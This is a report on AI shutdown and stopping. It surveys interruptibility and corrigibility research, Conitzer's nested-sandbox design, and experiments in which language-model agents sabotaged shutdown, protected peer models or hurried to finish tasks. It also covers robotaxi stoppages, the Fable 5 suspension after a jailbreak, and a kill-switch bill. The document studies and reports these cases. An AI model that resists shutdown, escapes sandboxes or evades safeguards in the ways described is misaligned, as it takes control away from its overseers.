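An agent may also learn by trial and error to avoid interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined how a learning agent can end up behaving as if nobody had ever interrupted it.

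"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch more valuable boxes from outside. When it rains, a human interrupts the robot outside and makes it go back in. Suppose that sorting is worth 6, fetching is worth 10, a forced return is worth nothing and it rains half the time. Trips outside are then worth 5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even in good weather.

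Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they update the estimate using the reward received and the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, which outside is fetching, so going out keeps a value of 10 however often the human forces the robot back. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, including forced returns, so its estimate for going out falls to 5. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

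An agent that learns this way gains nothing from preventing interruptions, because interruptions don't lower its estimates. But this is guaranteed only in the long run, and only if interruptions leave the agent enough chances to try every action. It also depends on how interruptions are recorded in the training data. If a power cut ends a trial and the trial is recorded as a trip outside that earned no reward, even a Q-learning agent will learn to stay indoors.

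A more basic objection is that an agent that can plan could work out what it would lose from a future shutdown without ever being interrupted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see work on safe interruptibility and their off-switch game as complementary. Safe interruptibility keeps a human's interventions from distorting what an agent learns, and the off-switch game is used to study whether the agent's best plan leaves the human free to intervene.

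### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown why the three requirements of the shutdown problem conflict for an ordinary utility-maximising agent. Benavoli and colleagues restate two of his results. The first is that an agent with a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. The second is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Thornley's third theorem is that an agent that cares enough about the future may give something up now to control the button later.

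He proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would have preferences between courses of events in which shutdown comes at the same time, but none between those in which it comes at different times. Whether the invoice agent is going to stop at noon or in the evening, it prefers to pay more invoices correctly before then. But it has no preference between stopping at noon and stopping in the evening.

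An agent can lack a preference between two outcomes without being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, a small improvement to one would make it prefer that one. Under Thornley's proposal, adding one more correct payment to the evening outcome still doesn't make the agent prefer it to stopping at noon. The agent therefore has no reason to give up even a little to delay its shutdown.

Critics object that incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable. Suppose an agent could stop at noon with ten invoices paid, and somebody offers it an evening stop instead. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. If somebody then offers it a noon stop with nine invoices paid, it may accept that too, leaving it with a worse outcome than the one it gave up. Thornley replies that the agent can follow a rule against choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.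 This rule blocks the second trade without giving the agent a preference about when it stops. Thornley and several co-authors have begun to study whether training can reliably produce incomplete preferences in large models, but the question is still open.

### Absolute priority for the stop command

Benavoli and colleagues propose a different change, in which obeying the stop command always outranks the agent's other work. They start from the idea that the value of stopping has to depend on what the human has asked for, because an agent that always values stopping will try to cause its own shutdown, and one that always values running will try to prevent it.

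The simplest way to give an agent a reason to accept shutdown is to add a bonus for doing as the human asks. If each correct payment is worth 10 and the bonus is worth 1,000, the agent stops on command as long as stopping means missing fewer than a hundred payments. But an agent that expects to process thousands of invoices would score higher by ignoring the command. Making the bonus infinite doesn't work either, because paying five invoices and paying fifty would then both score infinity, so the agent couldn't tell which was better.

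Benavoli and colleagues therefore use two numbers to represent the agent's utility. The first records whether the agent has followed the shutdown instruction. The second measures its work and counts only when options tie on the first, so no number of paid invoices can outweigh a stop command. Such utilities are called lexicographic, because they rank options the way a dictionary orders words, and non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lower good adds up to the higher one.

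Absolute priorities can paralyse an agent when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries a small risk of killing someone, so a robot that gives absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive anywhere. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a stop command is much clearer than a general moral rule, and that operators can prepare for its consequences. A plane's autopilot can be switched off safely if a qualified pilot is on board.

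This reply is persuasive where the safe state is known, but the model assumes that the agent knows whether the human wants it to stop. A real agent has to work this out from messages that may be forged or never arrive. If it gave absolute priority to never missing a command, it might refuse any work that even slightly raised the chance of missing one. If it gave priority only to commands it had received, it could benefit from not receiving them. Benavoli and colleagues also leave open how to build their utility function into a working system.

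### An AI that aims to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) drops the requirement that an agent should not try to cause its own shutdown. It explores a design in which the AI's main goal is to shut down quickly and gracefully, and the AI does useful work if it can't shut down. Martin, Everitt and Hutter, and later Goldstein and Robinson, had discussed similar ideas.

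In Conitzer's design, the AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (computing environments that restrict what it can reach), with the shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is weak enough that an AI with any dangerous capability could get out. For example, the designers might set up a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could then immediately achieve its main goal of being shut down. A weaker AI, unable to reach the page, would have nothing better to do than the work people gave it.

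Such an AI might do a lot of damage on its way to shutdown. It could change the world to make its plan more likely to succeed, or launch other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Conitzer proposes making the shutdown button by far the easiest route and stating in the goal that other routes are unacceptable. He concedes that stating a goal precisely is hard, and that a language model's prompt is only one of the things that shape its output.

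He also sketches an argument that developers using this design would never create a dangerous AI. It rests on four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of capabilities, some weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will test an AI that can escape but is not yet dangerous before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI will immediately escape and press the button.
4. The developers will then stop building stronger AI.

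The fourth assumption looks especially doubtful. A company whose AI keeps shutting itself down has an incentive to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. People might also come to depend on an AI that has worked for years, and then lose it when it finds a way out. Conitzer suggests using tests that an AI either passes immediately or never passes. He presents the design as a failsafe to combine with other methods.

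### Keeping shutdown behaviour through updates

Even a design that works may stop working when the system changes. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. The paper requires such an agent to keep its shutdown behaviour when it modifies itself, and to build that behaviour into any new systems it creates.

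One method they examined fails this requirement. It adjusts the agent's utility so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. This removes the agent's reason to press the button or stop others from pressing it, but also its reason to keep the button working. Suppose the invoice agent writes a helper program to process receipts. Code that makes the helper obey a stop command adds nothing to the agent's expected score. If that code takes time to write or slows the helper down, the agent expects a higher score by leaving the code out.

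An agent can also lose its shutdown behaviour when human developers update it, even if they don't change the code that handles a stop. In the off-switch game, an agent has reason to defer because it is uncertain. An update that makes the invoice agent better at recognising genuine invoices might raise its confidence from 60 to 99 percent. The clerk's acceptable error rate would then fall from about 43 percent to 2 percent, and an agent that used to defer might start to act on its own. Further training for speed or persistence could have a similar effect on a language model by rewarding it for finishing tasks despite obstacles.

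Operators need to repeat their shutdown drills after a substantial update to the model and include any agents the main agent has created.

### Evidence from experiments

Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on resistance to shutdown but have no robust solution yet. Several experiments have measured how often current models resist:

- Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found that several leading models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task, in some cases up to 97 percent of the time, despite instructions not to interfere.
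- A small replication with one of the models, o4-mini, found resistance in about 15 percent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of 1,000 in the original, according to BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*.
- Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that models also acted to protect other models from shutdown, at rates of up to 99 percent.
- In September 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff reported that agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of multi-agent runs, against 8.4 percent of control runs. Financial Express notes that they tested 17 models.
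- Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found much lower rates when they inserted shutdown requests into ordinary coding work, with agents failing to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of tests, depending on the set of tasks.

The coffee argument doesn't easily explain Knecht and her co-authors' result. Etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that their agents had no task that a shutdown would interrupt. Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated the sabotage, and presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably. An explicit ban helped only partly. The agents may have been responding to how the situation was described more than calculating what would serve a goal.

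Wording and context also matter in other experiments. Developers usually intend the system prompt to take precedence over a user's message. Yet Benavoli and colleagues point out that, in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments, most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that unclear instructions can produce the same behaviour as a drive to survive. In its tests, Google's Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the setup might be a trick. The paper still treats the original result as a legitimate concern, because developers can't foresee every situation their instructions will have to cover.

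Biyani and colleagues tried to remove one source of ambiguity by letting agents check whether a request to stop carried the operator's valid signature. With this check, Anthropic's Fable 5 complied with every request in command-line tasks, while the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 11.7 percent. In a smaller set of runs without the check, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23 percent of requests and Qwen with 47.5 percent. An update to the harness that dropped the check could therefore change how often an agent stops, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

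Some agents that didn't comply called the request suspicious, and others put the task first. When a message warned an agent that it had used 95 percent of its budget and told it to stop, the agent sometimes hurried to finish instead.

Caution about unverified shutdown requests has some value, because a model that readily obeys them may score well on a shutdown test and still be easy for an attacker to halt. When the researchers planted fake shutdown requests in files that agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only one.

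Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two other models, acting as judges, estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged about 0.95 for one benchmark, about 0.98 for the other, and 0.79 for transcripts based on real developers' conversations. This suggests that tests built from real work are harder to recognise as tests, though the judges' ratings don't establish what the tested models recognised.

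These rates all come from controlled settings and don't show how often deployed agents would resist. Biyani and colleagues covered only software work and goals given in the agents' instructions. They recorded how an agent replied to a shutdown request but didn't check that any process had ended. They also didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent the request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant.

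## Robotaxis, where stopping can be the hazard

A machine that stops readily can still do harm if it stops in the wrong place or in the wrong way. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, pulled over after a collision when it should have stayed still. In 2025 and 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo and Baidu blocked traffic by standing still.

### The minimal risk condition

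When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it must reach a minimal risk condition. SAE, an engineering body that publishes standard terms for automated driving, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that despite the name, the remaining risk doesn't have to be minimal in any objective sense.

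A robotaxi may stop because its software detects a malfunction or a collision, or because the company orders its cars to pull over. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that a car also generally stops when it is unsure what to do and asks a remote worker for help. That pause is meant to be short, but the car blocks the road while it waits.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, designed its robotaxis to stop in different ways depending on how much of the car still worked. A car with a fault that threatened its driving would pull over. A car that lost part of its main driving system would switch to a backup, slow down gradually and avoid places such as intersections. If the main system failed completely, the car would stop quickly in its lane, which is a bad place to stop but takes almost no driving to reach.

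These levels appear in Cruise's (2024) filing to California's utilities regulator. The filing contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both after the crash described next.

### The pullover that dragged a pedestrian

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

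Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds from the Cruise car's data:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | What the car's software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph. | It is tracking both, but has not considered that they might collide. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. | It tracks her only intermittently. |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer away. | Something is occupying the road ahead. |
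| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. | A collision has occurred, at the side of the car. |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath. | After a side collision, the car should leave the flow of traffic. |
| 1.83 | The car moves off, dragging her. | No person is under the car. |
| 5.8 | One wheel's rotation no longer matches the others'. | The car has a fault and should stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on. | |

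The decisive error was in locating the impact. The software inferred where a collision had happened from where it had tracked objects just beforehand. The pedestrian was so low and close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only one raised leg. That leg was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

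After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For a side collision, the software was less drastic and had the car stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position and the car drove on to find another.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The pullover worked as designed but relied on an incorrect assessment of the scene. Moving out of traffic after a minor side collision is usually sensible, because another vehicle might hit a car that stays in the road. In this case a person was under the car, so any movement risked serious injury. The car has to distinguish between these situations before it pulls over.

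The car had evidence that it was in the second situation. One of its cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened. By then the car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a short wait for remote staff is justified after any detected collision. He suggests the designers may not have required one because earlier Cruise cars had stranded themselves in traffic, and the company had faced intense criticism for it.

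Exponent depended on data from Cruise, and parts of its report are redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both investigations present the company as favourably as possible. Their account of the pullover is more credible because it is damaging to Cruise.

### The recall and the end of the service

Cruise kept its driverless fleet on the road after the crash. Its chief executive called the event an "extremely rare" edge case, according to the law firm's report cited by Koopman. The company spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out whether the same thing could happen again.

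Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a fleet that drove a million miles a week would expect such a collision every ten weeks to two years.

The recall covered 950 copies of the driverless software. Cruise or General Motors owned all the cars, so no customer had to bring one in. To fix the problem, Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses how the car responds. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It installed the update first on test cars with human supervisors, and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before returning that fleet to service.

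Fixing the software could not restore Cruise's permission to operate. On 3 October, the company had met regulators and played, or tried to play, a video of the crash without pointing out that the car had dragged the pedestrian while pulling over. Connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing the video properly. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pullover. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere.

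Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

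### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before crossing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for confirmation, which added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller outages.

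Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator in a filing that some lights were dark from noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining cases people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle.

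SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, refers instead to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, so that figure probably counts stops rather than individual cars. The two accounts agree much more closely on retrievals. SFCTA reports at least 63, which is close to the number calculated from Waymo's percentage.

Waymo's and SFCTA's accounts of the harm differ in emphasis. At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

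Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo's remedies fit that diagnosis. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests.

The second remedy removes some human checks. A worker used to judge a particular intersection, whereas the blackout mark covers a whole region. Waymo presents the 7,000 crossings as a success but doesn't say how many a worker confirmed, so they are weak evidence of how safely the cars will cross without that confirmation.

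### Why the queue grew so quickly

A simple model shows how a system that works well every day can fail within minutes. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes a worker half a minute. Together the workers can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each moving car sends a request once every 40 minutes, so the fleet makes about 20 requests a minute, half of what the workers can handle.

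Then the lights go out, and each moving car sends a request once every 10 minutes. With all 800 cars moving, that would be 80 requests a minute, twice the workers' capacity. The queue grows until 400 cars are stopped and the 400 still moving send only 40 requests a minute. Each stopped car then waits about 400 ÷ 40 = 10 minutes. Roughly 250 cars are stopped after the first ten minutes.

| Situation | Requests a minute if all cars were moving | Answers a minute, at most | Cars stopped at any moment | Time until a car gets its answer |
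|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 20 | 40 | About 10 | Half a minute |
| Blackout | 80 | 40 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Blackout, twice as many cars | 160 | 40 | 1,200 | 30 minutes |
| Blackout, twice as many workers | 80 | 80 | About 40 | Under a minute |
| Blackout, cars ask a quarter as often | 20 | 40 | About 10 | Half a minute |

During the blackout, the number of moving cars depends on the number of workers, not the size of the fleet. With 20 workers it stays at 400, so every further car that enters the area adds one to the queue. The company could withdraw half its fleet without reducing the number of moving cars, which is a strong argument for suspending service early. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests had begun to surge.

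All the numbers in the model are assumptions. SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote workers to cars. The model also leaves out effects that would make matters worse. For example, a car may have permission to go but be blocked by another robotaxi. Stanford CIS notes that staff might have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately.

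Waymo told the March hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services, whose staff are best placed to report which car is blocking an ambulance. City officials said the company took almost an hour to respond in one case.

Remote help also depends on a connection, so adding remote workers wouldn't help cars that can't reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire.

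### Fleets that stop together

The largest stoppage reported in 2026 had no obvious external trigger. On the evening of 31 March, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, halted on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, and the authorities sent officers and company staff to the scene, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

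Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer's estimate that the outage involved at least 100 cars. Police reported no injuries and said that passengers could get out safely. A fuller version of the Reuters story in GDN Online says that some hesitated because of heavy traffic. Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that passengers were stranded for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

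The police's phrase "system failure" does not identify the cause, which they were still investigating when these reports appeared. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. Pulling over, the maneuver that injured the pedestrian in San Francisco, would probably have made these passengers safer.

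Wuhan and San Francisco also show why a company can't judge a fleet by the reliability of its individual cars. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stalled in traffic for one hour in every thousand. If the cars fail independently, about one is stalled at any time, and a recovery crew can deal with it. If they all depend on the same server, map or software version, all 1,000 may stall in the same hour and block a thousand lanes at once, even though the average time stalled per car is the same.

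Fail-closed design can create such a shared cause. If every car has to stop when it loses contact with a central server, one server fault stops the whole fleet. An operator can reduce this risk by dividing the cars among independent servers and staggering updates. Neither measure helps with a blackout, which affects every car in the area, so the operator also needs a limit on how many cars may stop in one district before it begins to withdraw the others.

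### Falling back to a simpler system

Some systems have no safe stopped state. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to monitor patients' heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and to warn nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate in the next few hours. If the system stops, the patients still need monitoring, and nurses may mistake the lack of warnings for good news.

The hospital therefore needs a simpler fallback system that takes over the essential part of the work. This could be a bedside monitor that sounds an alarm whenever a reading crosses a fixed limit. The monitor can't predict anything, and it will probably raise more false alarms. But it can run on its own battery without the hospital network, so a failure that disables the AI system is unlikely to disable the monitor too. Cruise's backup driving system was similarly simple, since it only had to bring the car to a stop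 in a reasonable place.

The switch to the fallback should not depend on the failed system reporting its own failure. In the hospital, the AI system could send a signal every few seconds, and the bedside monitors could alert staff if the signal stops. Nurses would then know they no longer have early warnings and could visit the sickest patients more often. If the monitors failed as well, nurses would have to check every patient by hand. If the ward had cut its staff because the AI system was reliable, the remaining nurses would face the same problem as Waymo's remote workers, with everyone needing help at once.

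A backup triggered by a missing signal will not activate when the main system is running but wrong. Before the collision, the Cruise car's main system was working but had misinterpreted the scene, and the car was not in any state that would have triggered its backup. A fairly crude check on wheel rotation eventually stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet. The hospital should likewise keep the fixed-limit alarms running alongside the AI system at all times, so that dangerously low oxygen sets off an alarm even if the AI system rates the patient's risk as low.

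For a robotaxi, a comparable rule would be to stay still after any contact with a person or an unidentified object until somebody has checked the scene. This relies on remote workers, but collisions rarely happen to many cars at once, so the queue would normally be short. Hundreds of cars may meet a dark traffic light within minutes, however, so a car that has detected no collision and gets no answer needs a way to clear the intersection on its own. For example, it could treat the intersection as a four-way stop and then park at the nearest safe kerb.

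## Shutdown by government order: the Fable 5 suspension and the AI Kill Switch Act

Waymo chose when to take its cars off the road in San Francisco. Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew its two newest models from every customer in June 2026 because of a US government order. Congress had passed no law for halting AI systems, so the government used export controls. A bill introduced six weeks later would create a specific power to halt them, though it might not have applied to the June case.

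### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safety classifiers. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations working on defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

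The government learned of Amazon's report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

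CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive applied only to foreigners, so American users could have kept their access. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the directive included foreigners living in the United States.

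Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter cited national security authorities without explaining the specific concern, and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. Anthropic considered the bypass too narrow to justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

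Anthropic later tested whether other models could match the technique's results. Every model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the suspension denied attackers very little. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and finished them after the government had to decide. On 12 June, officials could not rule out that a narrow bypass was the first sign of a broader one. Their reasoning is hard to judge because, as Perez notes, the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis.

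### A stop that worked but was too coarse

The suspension stopped people from using the models because Anthropic controlled access to them. Anthropic could not have withdrawn a model whose weights anyone could download, since copies would have kept running on other people's computers. An order to one developer also leaves its competitors' models available. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that a US order could not reach as easily.

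The suspension was much broader than the problem. The government was worried about one way of getting help with software vulnerabilities, but people who used Fable 5 to translate letters or summarise contracts lost access too. Nationality was also a poor way to separate dangerous users from harmless ones. If Anthropic had been able to apply the directive exactly, an American criminal would have kept access and a foreign Anthropic engineer repairing the safeguards would have lost it.

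The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would make a similar order less disruptive, but a developer might have to collect identity documents from millions of people in case the government issued another order. Developers would be better prepared if they could quickly block particular kinds of request, which is how Anthropic eventually dealt with the bypass.

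Customers could still fall back on Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. If the company with the invoice agent had been using Fable 5, it could have switched to the older Opus 4.8, provided it had already tested its agent with that model. It would still have had to deal with any payments in progress.

### Conditions for starting again

Anthropic restored access in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but only to a small group of US organisations that it could assess. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

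In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

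Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards).

Perez describes this as a structured reopening, sequenced and based on evidence, and finds that existing provisions for stopping AI almost entirely omit it. Anthropic and the government worked out the terms while the models were offline, so on 12 June Anthropic couldn't know what it had to prove, and its customers couldn't estimate how long the suspension would last. Airlines with grounded Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, by contrast, eventually had a list of required corrections.

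One obstacle to setting conditions in advance is that the industry has no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools offer.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
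- Discoverability: how easily somebody else could obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. A government could use such a scale to decide when to order a suspension and when to lift it. But developers benefit from low scores, so a body independent of them should do the scoring. A rule for restarting would also need to name the official who decides and set a deadline for the decision. Otherwise, a developer that has repaired a fault might never get an answer.

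OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request, complying under protest, according to Perez. The delay was based on voluntary agreements rather than a government order. An executive order from early June had encouraged cooperation on frontier models (the most capable ones) but did not authorise mandatory approval before release.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

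Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill would require AI developers to be able to disable their own systems and to obey emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security, which would have no direct access to their servers.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company falls under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

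Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain stop mechanisms. Some mechanisms would be mandatory, while the Secretary would only have to consider requiring others. The table applies each mechanism to the Fable 5 case.

| Measure | Compulsory? | What it could have meant for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use | Yes | Blocking the reported technique or the accounts using it |
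| End user access | Yes | Withdrawing the model from all customers, as Anthropic did |
| Stop inference (the running of a model to produce output) | Yes | Ending its use inside Anthropic as well |
| Shut down the system | Yes | Taking the whole service out of operation |
| Throttle speed, access or computing power | For the Secretary to consider | Limiting how many requests each user could make |
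| Disable or restrict a capability | For the Secretary to consider | Refusing all cybersecurity requests |
| Move dependent operations to a backup or earlier version | For the Secretary to consider | Transferring customers to Opus 4.8 |

The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, since an emergency order may affect a hospital or power company that has built the model into its work. The bill's main protection for these users is the fallback to a backup or earlier version, but the Secretary could leave it out of the rules. An earlier version helps only if the developer has kept it running and its customers' software still works with it.

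The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
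- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without authorisation.

Only the second kind requires a minimum amount of harm. Read literally, the first could cover a coding agent that ignores a request to stop and hurries to finish its task, as some agents did in the experiments by Biyani and colleagues. The company would have to report each covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. A developer with millions of users might therefore have to report many trivial events, and officials could miss an important one. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which protects against an excessive response but doesn't reduce the number of reports.

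The triggers are also narrow in that the Secretary could halt a model only after an incident, not because of what it might do. The bill probably would not have authorised the Fable 5 suspension, because the Amazon researchers had persuaded the model to help them and nobody had reported deaths, major damage or a model pursuing its own goal. The bill also would not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls again in a similar case.

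### How an emergency order would work

A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatically recorded operating data), notify affected users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify this through audits, inspections or other forensic methods.

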